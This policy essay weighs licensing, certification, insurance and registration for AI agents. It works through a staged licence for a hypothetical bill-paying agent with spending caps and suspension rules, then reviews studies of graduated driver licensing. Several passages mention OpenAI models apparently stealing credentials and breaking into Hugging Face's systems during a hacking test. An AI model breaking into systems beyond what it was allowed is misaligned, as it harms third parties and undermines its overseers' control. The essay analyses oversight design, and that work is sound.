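|---|---|
| Function | The agent may read a customer's invoices and pay them from the customer's account. It may not borrow, invest, open accounts or change its own limits. |
| Autonomy | It may pay a company that the customer has paid before. It must ask the customer to approve any other payment. |
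| Spending cap | Without approval, it may pay up to $500 at a time and $2,000 per household per month. The bank's payment system enforces both caps. |
| Users | Adults with ordinary household accounts. No business accounts, and no customers whom the bank has recorded as needing help to manage money. |
| Identity | The agent identifies itself to the bank with its own credentials and never uses the customer's password. The customer can revoke its access at any time. |
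| Logs | The bank keeps a record of each payment, refusal and approval for three years, with the invoice, the version of the model and the time the customer took to approve. |
| Entry test | An outside examiner gives the agent 7,000 genuine invoices and 3,000 forgeries that the start-up has not seen. The agent must pay fewer forgeries than experienced clerks do, and reject no more genuine invoices. |
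| Stage 1 | 1,000 households for three months. Customers approve every payment. |
| Stage 2 | 10,000 households for six months, with caps of $100 per payment and $400 per month. |
| Stage 3 | Up to 100,000 households with the full caps, if losses in stage 2 were no higher than among similar customers who paid their own bills. |
| Suspension | All customers go back to approving every payment within an hour if the bank confirms 20 wrong payments in a day, or if the logs fail. The regulator can order the same at any time. |
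| Updates | A change to the model, instructions or tools requires a new entry test with new forgeries. A new model also spends a month at stage 2. Urgent security fixes can go live at once if customers approve every payment until the agent passes. |

The bank can enforce the spending caps with ordinary software, whatever the agent tries. It can't so easily enforce the rule about familiar companies, because companies change their bank accounts and criminals pose as companies that have done so. The agent has to judge whether the invoice is real, so the entry test focuses on forged invoices.

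Suppose the clerks pay 12 of the 3,000 forgeries, or 0.4%, and the agent pays none. If the agent's true failure rate were 0.1%, its chance of making no mistakes in the test would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The examiner could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate was below 0.1%, at least for forgeries like those in the test. But criminals can use different kinds of forgeries, and they can keep trying. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who sent 10,000 forged invoices could expect ten payments.

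The caps limit the damage if the test misses something. At stage 2, the agent could misdirect at most $4 million in a month without anyone's approval, even if every copy failed at once. At stage 3, the maximum would be $200 million. That is a large amount to entrust to one model, so there is a suspension rule that works within an hour. Suspension lowers the agent's autonomy without switching it off, so people's bills can still get paid.

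The terms on identity follow a British review of AI in retail finance. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review calls for customers to be able to give agents bounded, revocable and verifiable authority, and for each agent to have its own identity. The UK has not yet defined such an identity. Until it does, a bank would have to rely on industry standards, of which there may be several.

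The rule on updates would be the hardest to follow, because the start-up would need the developer to announce changes in advance and keep the old version running during the new test, and a small customer may not be able to demand that. A law can easily miss this problem, as the Cicero bill does. It would require companies to keep a copy of every version of their system for two years, including its instructions and its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), so that officials could reconstruct a decision. But it exempts parts that the company can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. In a system like the bill-paying agent, that model is the part that decides whether an invoice is real.

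### Dividing a general model by use

The law can control the access points where a model gets power over something else. This is the best answer to the objection that a general-purpose model has too many uses to license one by one. Any chatbot can talk about money, but it needs access to an account to move any, and a bank can refuse access to unlicensed agents. Pharmacies could likewise refuse prescriptions from unlicensed agents. Hadfield and Koh's approved platforms would work in much the same way. Lawmakers would have to list the important access points, but there are far fewer of these than things a model can do.

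A gateway works only if it can detect agents. A customer might give an unlicensed agent their bank password and let it use the website as a person would. The bank may see nothing unusual, and the customer may prefer an agent without a $500 limit. A gateway also wouldn't necessarily stop an agent that steals credentials, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face break-in.

Advice often has no gateway. Under the Cicero bill, a service counts as clinical if people reasonably use it to perform clinical functions for a particular patient, even if the company never advertised it for that purpose. Suppose someone asks a general chatbot about back pain and then about chest pain. The chatbot is probably exempt for the first answer, but might need an L1 licence for the second if the person relies on it instead of a doctor. The company could train the chatbot to send people with chest pain to an emergency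 department, which would be good, or to refuse all medical questions, which might leave some people worse off.

Separate licences could also hide a fault that many systems share. If an update made a popular model slightly too likely to accept official-looking documents as genuine, banks might see a few more forged invoices, clinics a few more false referral letters, and insurers a few more inflated claims. Each regulator would notice at most a small rise in its own field, and might blame the start-up it had licensed. To find the common cause, regulators would have to record which model was behind each incident and share those records with each other. They would still need some power over the developer to get the model fixed.

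## The case against requiring permission in advance

Some critics would require neither kind of licence. The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic version of their argument in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) and applied it even to doctors. Patients often can't tell a good doctor from a bad one, but Friedman thought this was a reason to inform them, which a certificate can do. He thought people who know that a practitioner has no certificate should still be free to hire him, and a licensing requirement takes away this choice. Friedman also expected professions to use licences to keep out competitors.

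New York State requires barbers to complete 53 days of training, among other requirements, according to the Fraser Institute's *Policy Analysis* (2022), which updates Friedman's examples. If the state only certified barbers, those who had done the training could display a certificate, and customers who wanted a cheap trim could go to a barber without one. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, an early study of the licensed trades in Illinois, notes that complaints about unlicensed practice did not come from consumers. This counts against the view that licences mainly protect customers, though customers may not have known who was unlicensed.

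Certification could work similarly for the bill-paying agent. The start-up could pay an outside examiner to run the test with 10,000 invoices, then advertise the result. A household that rarely has much in its account might choose a cheaper agent with no certificate, while one that had already lost money to a forged invoice might look for the best score available. A licence sets one pass mark for everybody. If the regulator sets it too high, people keep paying bills by hand, and they also fall for forgeries and miss deadlines.

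### Nobody agrees on the test

A licence needs a test that an applicant can fail. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically and institutionally feasible, and found little agreement even about which harms regulation should address. Worthwhile aims can also conflict. For example, a company checking whether its hiring software discriminates by race needs to know applicants' race, which it might otherwise avoid collecting to protect their privacy. An examiner would have to decide how much privacy to give up for how much fairness, without an agreed way to measure either.

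Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the same research, warns that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for evaluating systems before release, which could take years to establish. Licensing would most burden those with the least money, including some who do useful safety research, and could leave a few rich companies with more of the market.

These objections only weakly support the alternatives to licensing, because Guha and colleagues raise many of them against registration, disclosure and auditing too. They conclude by recommending ways to make rules more feasible rather than rejecting them. The objections also apply much more to developer licences than to capability licences, which can use human performance as their standard.

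Even a good test can go out of date. The forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with a story about Alice, who works on safety at an AI company. After she has spent two months on a new danger, a colleague reminds her that her job is to get the model through the official tests. Congress approved those tests before the technology that worries her existed. The story is invented, so it can't show how often this would happen. But companies have limited safety staff, and a licensing test would determine what some of those staff work on. A regulator that noticed the new danger could update its tests without waiting for Congress.

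The US government has formally sided with the critics. Its executive order of June 2026 explicitly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to a Hoover Institution paper. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. But the government still intervened in June, when the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models.

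### Making companies pay for harm

Without licences, the main restraint on a company would be having to pay for the harm it causes. This works badly if the company has little to lose. Suppose the start-up behind the bill-paying agent is worth $5 million, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that misdirects $200 million. Better testing would halve that chance, preventing an average of $1 million of harm a year at a cost of $500,000. But the start-up can't lose more than $5 million, so the testing would save it only $25,000 a year on average. It would be better off financially if it skipped the testing and risked bankruptcy.

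Compulsory insurance could fix this. Suppose the law required $200 million of cover. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $2 million a year without the extra testing and $1 million with it. The testing would then save the start-up more than it cost, as long as the insurer could check that the testing was thorough.

If no insurer would cover an AI agent, however, the law would keep it off the market. Compulsory insurance is therefore a kind of licence that private companies grant. Opponents of state licensing can reply that insurers compete for customers and lose their own money when they misjudge a risk, while an official has little to lose by refusing a licence.

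Insurers also need to know when a court would make a company pay. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) lists that knowledge as one benefit of a sound liability regime. The commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, is reviewing rules from 1987 that let consumers claim for injury and some property damage without proving fault. Consumers must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, which the commission says may be difficult in complex technical cases.

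In a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027, the commission proposes to treat software and AI systems as products. In exceptionally difficult cases, a court could presume a defect unless the company showed otherwise. This would help someone injured by a faulty medical agent. A customer whose agent paid a forged invoice would probably need a different claim, such as breach of contract, because the loss would be purely financial.

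The EU is further ahead. Its member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement reformed product liability rules, according to Mondaq's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*. Under those rules, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale (*Law at the Speed of AI*).

### Registers, bonds and quality marks

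A victim also needs someone to sue. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, argues that existing law can't solve this problem alone and proposes three tiers of registration for AI agents:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can see it.
- Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and legal protections. Limited liability would be the incentive to join, and courts could lift the limit as a backstop.
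- Full registration requires a surety bond, a guarantee that pays up to a fixed amount if the operator fails to meet its obligations. The operator must also accept a contract for settling disputes.

Suppose the bill-paying agent had a $1 million bond. A customer who lost $500 could recover it from the bond even if the start-up had gone bankrupt. But if a fault cost 100,000 households $500 each, the bond would cover only 2% of the $50 million loss. The protection therefore depends heavily on the size of the bond, which somebody has to set.

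Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need and the system to sustain itself without government mandates. That seems optimistic for the most dangerous agents, because fraudsters would have no reason to sign up, even though honest operators would gain legal protection and perhaps customers' trust. Limited liability could also leave victims worse off than they are now if the operator didn't have to post a bond.

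Delaware is considering a more radical step, an "Artificial Intelligence Company" whose day-to-day affairs an AI agent could manage during a closely supervised trial, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026). The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan thinks legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she notes that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

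Voluntary quality marks for agents are at an early stage. Esther Dyson, in *A critical and timely question*, supports a planned .agent registry, which would list agents much as existing registries list websites. Owners who joined would have to meet transparency requirements. Dyson discloses that she advises the foundation behind the plan. A customer could learn from such a listing who owns an agent, but not how many forged invoices it pays.

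### Using the laws that already exist

Governments could also do more with existing law. On 30 October 2026 the British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). According to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement covers how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together as more people use them. Four US federal agencies had earlier made a similar pledge to enforce their own laws on automated systems, as VentureBeat's *US federal agencies pledge to uphold fairness and equality in AI systems* reports.

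This approach avoids having to define a powerful model or predict every use of one. It also gives firms less reason to approach regulators before a launch, whereas firms that needed a licence would have to. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the four British regulators set out what they expect of firms that bring agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

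The regulators had seemed less comfortable with existing law in April. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) summarises a DRCF blog post warning that agents were blurring liability, consent and user control. The two positions are compatible, since a law can apply to an agent and still be hard to enforce.

Existing law can also require permission, as the FCA has reminded companies whose AI agents move money. So anyone who wants Britain just to enforce its current laws is accepting capability licensing in finance.

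Courts have also begun to apply existing law to AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

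### When paying afterwards is not enough

Some harm is too large for anyone to pay for. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, neither the developer nor its insurers could compensate the victims. Smaller disasters can also be hard to insure when thousands of copies of an agent might fail on the same day, because the insurer would face all the claims at once. *Law at the Speed of AI* points to the opposite danger, that companies facing strict liability they can't manage or insure may stop using agents altogether, including useful ones.

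Other harm is spread too thinly for individuals to sue over. If a faulty agent overcharged a million people by $20 each, they would lose $20 million in total, but hardly anyone would go to court over $20. A class action, in which many people sue together, can help. Mondaq's *The Law Commission of England & Wales announces a review* discusses a possible regime for consumers but says any meaningful change is likely to be years away. A regulator could also sue on their behalf if it noticed the overcharging.

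Victims sometimes can't identify who harmed them. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agent had broken into its systems, and AI Frontiers warns that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse. Responsibility can be unclear even when every company involved is known. The DRCF, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, expects assigning responsibility to get harder as agents interact and errors cascade between them. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, thinks essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

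Licensing would not necessarily work better here. A criminal who hides an agent from the courts is unlikely to apply for a licence, and regulators would have as much trouble finding the owner as the courts would. Both approaches would need some way to connect an agent to a person.

Friedman's certificates have a different weakness, which is that they don't protect third parties. He accepted that the case for licensing is stronger when the harm falls on them, and gave the example of an incompetent doctor who starts an epidemic. The patient might have chosen that doctor knowingly, but the neighbours had no choice. Likewise, a quality mark on the models would not have helped Hugging Face, because it had no say in OpenAI's decision to run its test. An employer might accept a cheap, uncertified payroll agent even though its staff would miss their wages if the agent failed.

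Strangers can still sue, so this alone doesn't justify a licence. The case for requiring permission is strongest where strangers bear the harm and nobody could compensate them. The household version of the bill-paying agent is far from meeting those conditions, because customers choose it, the bank can trace the payments in its logs, and an insurer could probably cover the losses. An agent that can find and exploit unknown software flaws is much closer to meeting them.

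### What should change people's minds

The case against licensing would be weaker if insurers refused to cover AI agents or charged careful and careless operators the same premium, or if strangers kept suffering losses that the companies responsible couldn't pay. The most direct evidence would come from comparing similar places, such as US states that license medical AI and states that only certify it. If patients in the licensing states suffered fewer injuries per treatment without losing access to care, Friedman's argument would look much weaker for medicine.

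Supporters of licensing should become less confident if compulsory insurance led companies to test their agents more and the agents then did less harm. They should also reconsider if licences reduced harm only because people used agents less, or if most of the damage came from agents that had passed official tests or from people who would never apply for a licence.

California's lawsuit is limited evidence for either side. A win for the state would show that existing law can be enforced against a large developer, but the threat of a lawsuit already existed in July and did not prevent the break-in. Better evidence would be whether developers now pay for outside inspections before their riskiest tests, even where no law requires them.

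## What graduated driver licensing did to crashes

Researchers can compare fatal crashes in American states that had graduated licensing with those in states that didn't have it yet, because states introduced it in different years and with different limits, and a federal database records every fatal crash on a public road. This kind of comparison is still missing for AI.

In the usual American version, drivers under 18 go through three stages. A learner permit lasts three to twelve months and allows driving only with a supervising adult. An intermediate licence lets teenagers drive alone, but not late at night, and many states also limit how many friends they can carry. A full licence removes both limits. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues report in *Association of Graduated Driver Licensing With Driver, Non-Driver, and Total Fatalities* that, per mile driven, 16-year-olds had about six times the fatal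 crash rate of drivers aged 30 to 54, which they attribute mainly to inexperience and risky driving. According to *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, crash risk typically peaks in the first two or three months after a young driver gets a licence and falls to adult levels within two years.

New Zealand introduced the first full graduated licensing scheme in 1987, and the idea spread to Australia and North America (*Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*). Florida was the first American state to adopt one, in 1996. Researchers in North Carolina first studied crash records and found that beginners' most dangerous trips were at night, often for fun and with several teenage passengers. Most night crashes happened between 9 p.m. and midnight rather than after midnight. The researchers then looked for a remedy and chose New Zealand's programme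 because two independent evaluations had found that it reduced crashes (Penn State, 2023).

### Fewer crashes at 16

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University carried out one of the first national studies, *National Evaluation of Graduated Driver Licensing Programs* (2006), for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It uses quarterly data from 43 states for 1994 to 2004 and adjusts for lasting differences between states and for changes over time. Sixteen-year-olds had 11% fewer fatal crashes per head where a three-stage programme was in force.

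Results varied with how many of seven features a programme had: a minimum age for each of the three stages, a waiting period before the intermediate licence, required practice hours, a night limit and a passenger limit. Programmes with five or more had fatal crash rates 18% to 21% lower than places with none, while those with fewer than five had no clear effect. Drivers in their twenties, who were exempt, showed no significant change under three-stage programmes, so safer roads or better policing probably don't explain the result.

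A year later, two of the same researchers, Baker and Chen (2007), found in *Nationwide Review of Graduated Driver Licensing* that 16-year-olds had 38% fewer fatal crashes and 40% fewer injury crashes under the most comprehensive programmes. The estimate nearly doubled between the two reports, so it must depend heavily on which programmes count as comprehensive and what they are compared with. Studies of single states vary even more. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway cite falls of 9% in Florida, 25% in Michigan and 57% in North Carolina.

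Estimates that include older teenagers are smaller. Dee et al. (2005), in *Graduated driver licensing*, found at least 5.6% fewer traffic deaths among 15- to 17-year-olds, with larger effects in stricter states. A basic law cut 16- and 17-year-olds' involvement in fatal crashes by 8% to 14% relative to drivers aged 21 to 25.

Reviews of the whole literature give mid-range estimates. Cochrane, a network that reviews health evidence, looked at 34 studies from four countries and found a median fall of 15.5% in crashes among 16-year-olds, according to Temple University's *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2019). *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* points out that none of those studies was a randomised trial, since a state can hardly choose at random which teenagers may drive after dark. *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (Masten, Thomas and colleagues,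 2015) combined 14 later American studies and found 16% fewer crashes at 16, 11% fewer at 17, and no reliable change at 18 or 19.

The same review does not show which features were responsible. Programmes with both a night limit and a passenger limit cut crashes among 16-year-old drivers by 18%, while those with only one cut them by 23%. The gap probably reflects other differences between states, such as how many parents and police officers took the rules seriously, rather than any harm from the extra limit.

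A fair estimate for the country as a whole is that graduated licensing reduced crashes among 16-year-old drivers by 10% to 20%, which is a good result for an inexpensive rule. Gilpin (2018), in *Licensure Provisions, Teen Licensing, and Vehicular Fatalities*, notes that deaths per head in crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 20 fell by 47.4% between 1996 and 2015. The laws explain only a small part of that fall, because they had a smaller effect at 17 and little or no effect at older ages. Simply comparing deaths before and after the laws would therefore give them far too much credit.

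### More crashes at 18

In September 2011, Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall published a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that made graduated licensing look much less successful. Most earlier studies had only followed drivers up to age 17. This one covered fatal crashes among drivers aged 16 to 19 in every state from 1986 to 2007, and compared quarters with and without a programme. According to the abstract, reproduced in the State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011), strong programmes, which limited both night driving and passengers, were associated with a 26% lower fatal crash rate at 16 but a 12% higher rate at 18.

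The public radio station KBIA reported that this amounted to 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds. The increase at 18 offset about 80% of the decrease at 16, leaving a net reduction of 262 fatal crashes. If the laws caused both changes, most of the crashes they seemed to prevent were only delayed by two years.

A 12% rise can cancel most of a 26% fall because 18-year-olds have more fatal crashes to begin with. The table applies the study's estimates to 100,000 teenagers at each age. The range is the 95% confidence interval, roughly how far chance alone could have moved the estimate.

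| Age | Fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Change under a strong programme | Range | Effect per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 26% lower | 35% lower to 16% lower | 7.3 prevented |
| 17 | 36.9 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher | 3.3 prevented |
| 18 | 46.2 | 12% higher | 1% higher to 23% higher | 5.5 added |
| 19 | 44.0 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher | 2.2 added |

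Over the four years, this comes to about 2.9 crashes prevented out of 155, or 2%. This calculation is rough because the starting rates are averages over the whole period, including some years under the new laws. Masten, Foss and Marshall's own estimate for the four ages combined was a 3% reduction, with a range from 8% fewer crashes to 3% more. Their study therefore can't rule out that strong programmes had no net effect on fatal crashes or slightly increased them.

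Masten (2011) was more positive in his doctoral thesis of the same year, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*. He included all four ages and weaker programmes, and estimated that special licensing rules for teenagers had prevented a net 544 driver involvements in fatal crashes over 12 years, 470 of them through three-stage programmes. The total of 544 is about 45 a year. Roughly 5,000 drivers and passengers aged 16 to 19 died each year, so even this favourable estimate is equivalent to less than 1% of those deaths.

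### Did teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the rules?

In most states the limits apply only to people under 18. A teenager who waits until 18 can skip the learner stage and start driving with no limits on night driving or passengers. Masten told KBIA that more 18-year-olds on the road were beginners, and that their inexperience might explain the rise. In California, the share of 16-year-olds with a licence fell from 27% in 1986 to 14% in 2007.

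This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. California's programme began only in 1998, so some of the fall in licensing may have come before it. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* also notes that there was little reliable information on when Americans first got their licences. When researchers asked young people why they had waited, few mentioned the rules. Many had no car or couldn't afford to run one.

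Fatal crashes may also be a poor measure of what the rules do. Denning, in *Does Graduated Licensing Make Teens Safer Drivers or Just Postpone the Risk?*, points out that they involve drinking and extreme speed more often than ordinary crashes do. A programme meant to give beginners practice shouldn't be expected to stop 18-year-olds from driving drunk. Masten, Thomas and colleagues found practically no change at 18 when they counted crashes of all kinds. Fatal crashes at that age were 8% higher, but the uncertainty range included zero. Studies that combined 18- and 19-year-olds found a clearer increase of 9%, so the question is still open.

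Foss, Masten and Martell (2014) tested Foss and Masten's earlier finding in *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure*. They followed more than 1.6 million new drivers in California and North Carolina from the day they could first drive alone until their first crash, for up to three years. They grouped drivers by starting age and by whether they started before or after their state's programme began. If skipping the programme made people dangerous drivers, those who started at 18 under the new system should have been more likely to crash than those who went through it at 16.

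People first licensed at 18 generally did not crash more than those licensed at 16. Before North Carolina's programme, 22.7% of people licensed at 16 crashed within a year, and afterwards 20.6% did. For those licensed at 18, the figures were 20.7% and 20.6%, and they then improved faster than those who had started at 16. California was an exception, because beginners aged 18 had the highest rate of injury crashes in their first six months. However, this was also true before the programme, and their rate hardly changed relative to that of older beginners. Foss and colleagues concluded that graduated licensing had not created a problem among 18-year-olds.

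That conclusion is slightly too optimistic. The study measured how often each new driver crashed and, as the paper acknowledges, couldn't show whether the rules had led people to wait. The total number of crashes at 18 also depends on how many people start driving at that age. In the study, people who started at 18 rose from 11% to 15% of all new drivers in California, and from 7% to 12% in North Carolina. Under the new system in California, 14% of those who started at 18 crashed in their first year. Those who had started at 16 were in their third year of driving by 18, and had about a 9% chance of a first crash. If some teenagers started at 18 instead of 16, crashes at 18 would rise even if beginners drove no worse than before.

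North Carolina's population was growing quickly through immigration, which might have produced some of the extra 18-year-old beginners. Foss and colleagues also cite several later studies that found no notable increase in licensing at 18. Dee et al. had earlier found no sign that teenagers who went through the programmes were at higher risk once they got full licences. The displacement finding looks less solid than it did in 2011, but nobody has refuted it.

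A state could remove the incentive to wait by applying the same stages to all new drivers, whatever their age. New Jersey is the only state that puts beginners aged 18 and over through the full process. Canada, Australia and New Zealand mostly cover all new drivers, or at least those under 25. People in Queensland start driving later than people in the US. An early evaluation there compared new drivers with fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 35 and adjusted for how many months they had held a licence. According to *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, the evaluation found that new drivers had only 4% fewer crashes after the rules were tightened, but 30% fewer fatal crashes.

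Teenagers who aren't driving might also be harmed in other ways, such as while cycling home in the dark. Zhu and colleagues checked for this using data on deaths from 1995 to 2012. At 16, they found no significant increase in deaths among passengers or among pedestrians and cyclists, and total traffic deaths fell by 11%. They estimated that this saved 966 lives, with a range of 326 to 1,601. At 17, deaths of pedestrians and cyclists were 21% higher, which was borderline statistically significant, and total deaths didn't change. So the lives saved at 16 were probably real, but it's unclear how many of those teenagers had only put off the risk.

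### Less driving or better driving

Four things could have reduced crashes at 16: teenagers drove less, drove in safer conditions, had more practice, or got their licences later. Later licensing partly overlaps with driving less, but it matters separately because it can shift the risk to a later age. Of the four, only practice should make someone a better driver after the restrictions end.

The simplest test is to measure crashes per licensed driver instead of per head of population. The per-head rate falls when fewer teenagers get licences, even if those who do drive crash as often as before. Masten, Thomas and colleagues found 17% fewer crashes per head among 16-year-olds but only 7% fewer per licensed driver, and the 7% could have been due to chance. Among 17-year-olds, the falls were 17% and 5%. More than half of the improvement therefore seems to have come from people who weren't yet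 driving alone.

This test has its own weakness, since two teenagers with the same licence may drive very different distances. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway got around the problem by comparing different kinds of two-car crash, as described earlier. Suppose there are *N* teenage drivers on the road for every adult driver, and a teenager is *θ* times as likely as an adult to cause a crash when two cars meet. If drivers mix evenly, crashes between two teenagers, between a teenager and an adult, and between two adults should occur in the proportions

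*N*²*θ* : *N*(1 + *θ*) : 1.

Multiplying the first number by the last and dividing by the square of the middle one cancels *N* and leaves *θ*/(1 + *θ*)², which depends only on how dangerous teenagers are compared with adults.

Suppose there is one teenager for every ten adults, and teenagers are three times as likely to cause a crash. For every 1,000 crashes between adults, there would be 400 mixed crashes and 30 between teenagers. If half the teenagers stopped driving, mixed crashes would fall to 200 and crashes between teenagers to 7.5, and the ratio would stay at 0.19. If they all kept driving but were half as likely to cause a crash, the numbers would fall to 250 and 15, and the ratio would rise to 0.24.

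The method assumes that drivers mix evenly, but teenagers leaving the same school car park at three o'clock do not. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway checked how much this assumption mattered. Their finding that teenagers drove less, not better, also fits what other researchers found with different methods. In Wisconsin, crashes per 16-year-old fell by 13.8%, but the odds that a 16-year-old driver was at fault did not change significantly (*Graduated driver licensing in Wisconsin*). After the law, 16-year-olds there were more likely to have an adult in the car and less likely to carry two or more teenage passengers, so safer conditions may have helped a little.

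Gilpin tested the provisions one at a time by comparing states that adopted them with states that did not. Four of the seven had some effect on 16- and 17-year-olds, and all the effects disappeared when the provisions no longer applied. Deaths per licensed driver hardly changed. *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws, Teen Licensure, and Vehicular Fatalities*, a conference paper from the same project, gives figures for each provision. Making teenagers wait until at least 16 and a half to drive alone had by far the largest effect, cutting deaths by 14.0% and licences by 34.9%. Deaths fell by much less than licences, perhaps because the teenagers who put off driving would have driven less, or more carefully, than the rest.

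The same paper found that night limits reduced licensing by 9.4% but had no effect on deaths. This counts against the view that the programmes work by keeping beginners off the road at the most dangerous time. Earlier national research, which Masten, Thomas and colleagues summarise, had found fatal crash rates 20% lower where the limit began at 8 p.m. and 9% lower where it began at 1 a.m. The two results are hard to reconcile, and it may be impossible to isolate the effect of a night limit because states usually introduce several rules at once.

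Required practice had the worst results. Deaths were 6.9% higher in states that required a set number of supervised hours, and in Masten's thesis this was the only core feature that never reduced fatal crashes overall. Practice itself is very unlikely to be bad for learners, but requiring parents to sign for 50 hours may not produce much extra practice.

Some evidence does point to better driving. *Graduated driver licensing laws and insurance collision claim frequencies of teenage drivers* covered only licensed, insured teenagers, so a fall in the number of licensed teenagers can't explain its results. Under laws rated good, 16-year-olds made 20% fewer collision claims than under laws rated poor, and older teenagers made slightly fewer. But teenagers under the laws rated good may also have driven fewer miles. Foss and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Zhu and others, which estimated that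 better driving accounted for about half the fall in fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but found no effect among 17-year-olds.

Ohio requires drivers under 18 to take professional lessons as well as go through the usual stages. Walshe, Romer and colleagues studied 136,643 people there (*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, 2022) and found that 16- and 17-year-olds did better on the licence tests than 18- to 24-year-olds, who were exempt from these requirements. The younger group also crashed less in their early months than people who started at 18. Family income or differences in who chooses to start early could explain some of this, but lessons may also reduce crashes more than the stages do alone. Walshe, Romer and colleagues favour more training before the licence because driver error still causes about three-quarters of beginners' crashes (*Variation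 in Young Driver Training Requirements by State*, 2024).

Together, the studies suggest that most of the benefit comes from teenagers driving less, some from their driving in safer conditions, and a small and uncertain part from greater skill. Driving less is still a real benefit, since a 16-year-old whose father drives him home from a party is safer than one who drives himself, and he doesn't have to miss the party. But the restrictions burden teenagers who have no other way to get to work.

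### Learner drivers and AI agents

The people who designed these programmes had three advantages. They already knew when beginners tended to crash, so they could restrict only those hours. Each licence covered one learner, whose mistakes endangered only a few people at a time. Violations were also fairly easy to spot. A police officer can see that it's dark and that four people are in the car, though the driver's age is harder to judge and many teenagers break the rules.

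An AI agent with a narrow function can have the first advantage. Banks already know a lot about payment fraud, so the licence for a bill-paying agent can restrict payments to a new payee or a changed account number, much as a graduated driving licence restricts late-night driving. A general-purpose agent has no comparable record of failures. Before July 2026, OpenAI did not know its models would respond to a hacking test by breaking into another company, and a regulator would have struggled to write a limit for that in advance.

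Limits on an agent can be firmer than limits on a teenager. A learner who has the car keys can break a ban on night driving, whereas a bank's software can block any payment over $500. But software can enforce only the limits it can measure. A rule that the agent should ask the customer "when in doubt" lacks an observable trigger such as sunset, because nobody outside the agent can see when it is in doubt.

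Supervising an AI agent also differs from supervising a learner driver. A parent in the passenger seat can see the road and has good reason to watch it, since the parent would be in the crash too. Foss and colleagues call the supervised learner stage the most protective part of the system. A customer may approve an agent's payments without reading them, so requiring approval for every payment could protect people much less than a learner stage does.

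The comparison with teenage drivers is weakest where it treats copies of an AI agent as separate learners. Teenagers have different weaknesses, so they don't all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas copies of one agent share their faults. Good results from 1,000 households using the agent should therefore reassure a regulator less than good results from 1,000 separate drivers.

Shared faults do make an agent easier to assess. A clean first year is weak evidence about a particular teenager, since almost 80% of North Carolina's 16-year-old beginners had one. An agent that pays ten bills a month for each of 10,000 households makes 100,000 payments a month. If it sends one payment in 20,000 to the wrong account, the bank can expect about five mistakes in the first month and 30 in six months. The bank could learn more about the agent in a few months than a state ever learns about one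 driver. Each teenager has to learn about icy roads separately, but the start-up can fix a fault in every copy of the agent at once.

Most drivers get safer over their first two years without anybody intervening, but an AI agent may not improve with experience at all. Although some AI systems keep learning in use, many run on a model that stays the same until the developer changes it. Such an agent may handle its millionth invoice no better than its first, and it improves only when people study its mistakes and then retrain it or rewrite its instructions. The new version may be better overall and still make mistakes that the old one did not, so for a regulator it is a bit like a new driver using the previous driver's licence.

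A driving programme can therefore lift its limits mainly on a schedule, but an agent's licence should not. After six months without an update, the agent might be just as likely to pay a forgery as on its first day. If the regulator then raised the cap from $100 to $500, losses could rise fivefold even though the agent had a longer record. The stages would have limited exposure for a while, as Gilpin found with teenagers, but the effect would end when the limits did. The stages can do more for an agent only if somebody measures its error rate during that time and the regulator keeps the limits in place when the rate is too high.

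Most American states tied the limits to age, although the danger also came from inexperience, so they left out the many beginners who started driving at 18 or later. A licensing law for AI agents could make the same mistake if it put start-ups through every stage but exempted well-known developers or banks with long records. Even a bank that has handled payments safely for a century has no experience of letting an AI agent make them when it first does so.

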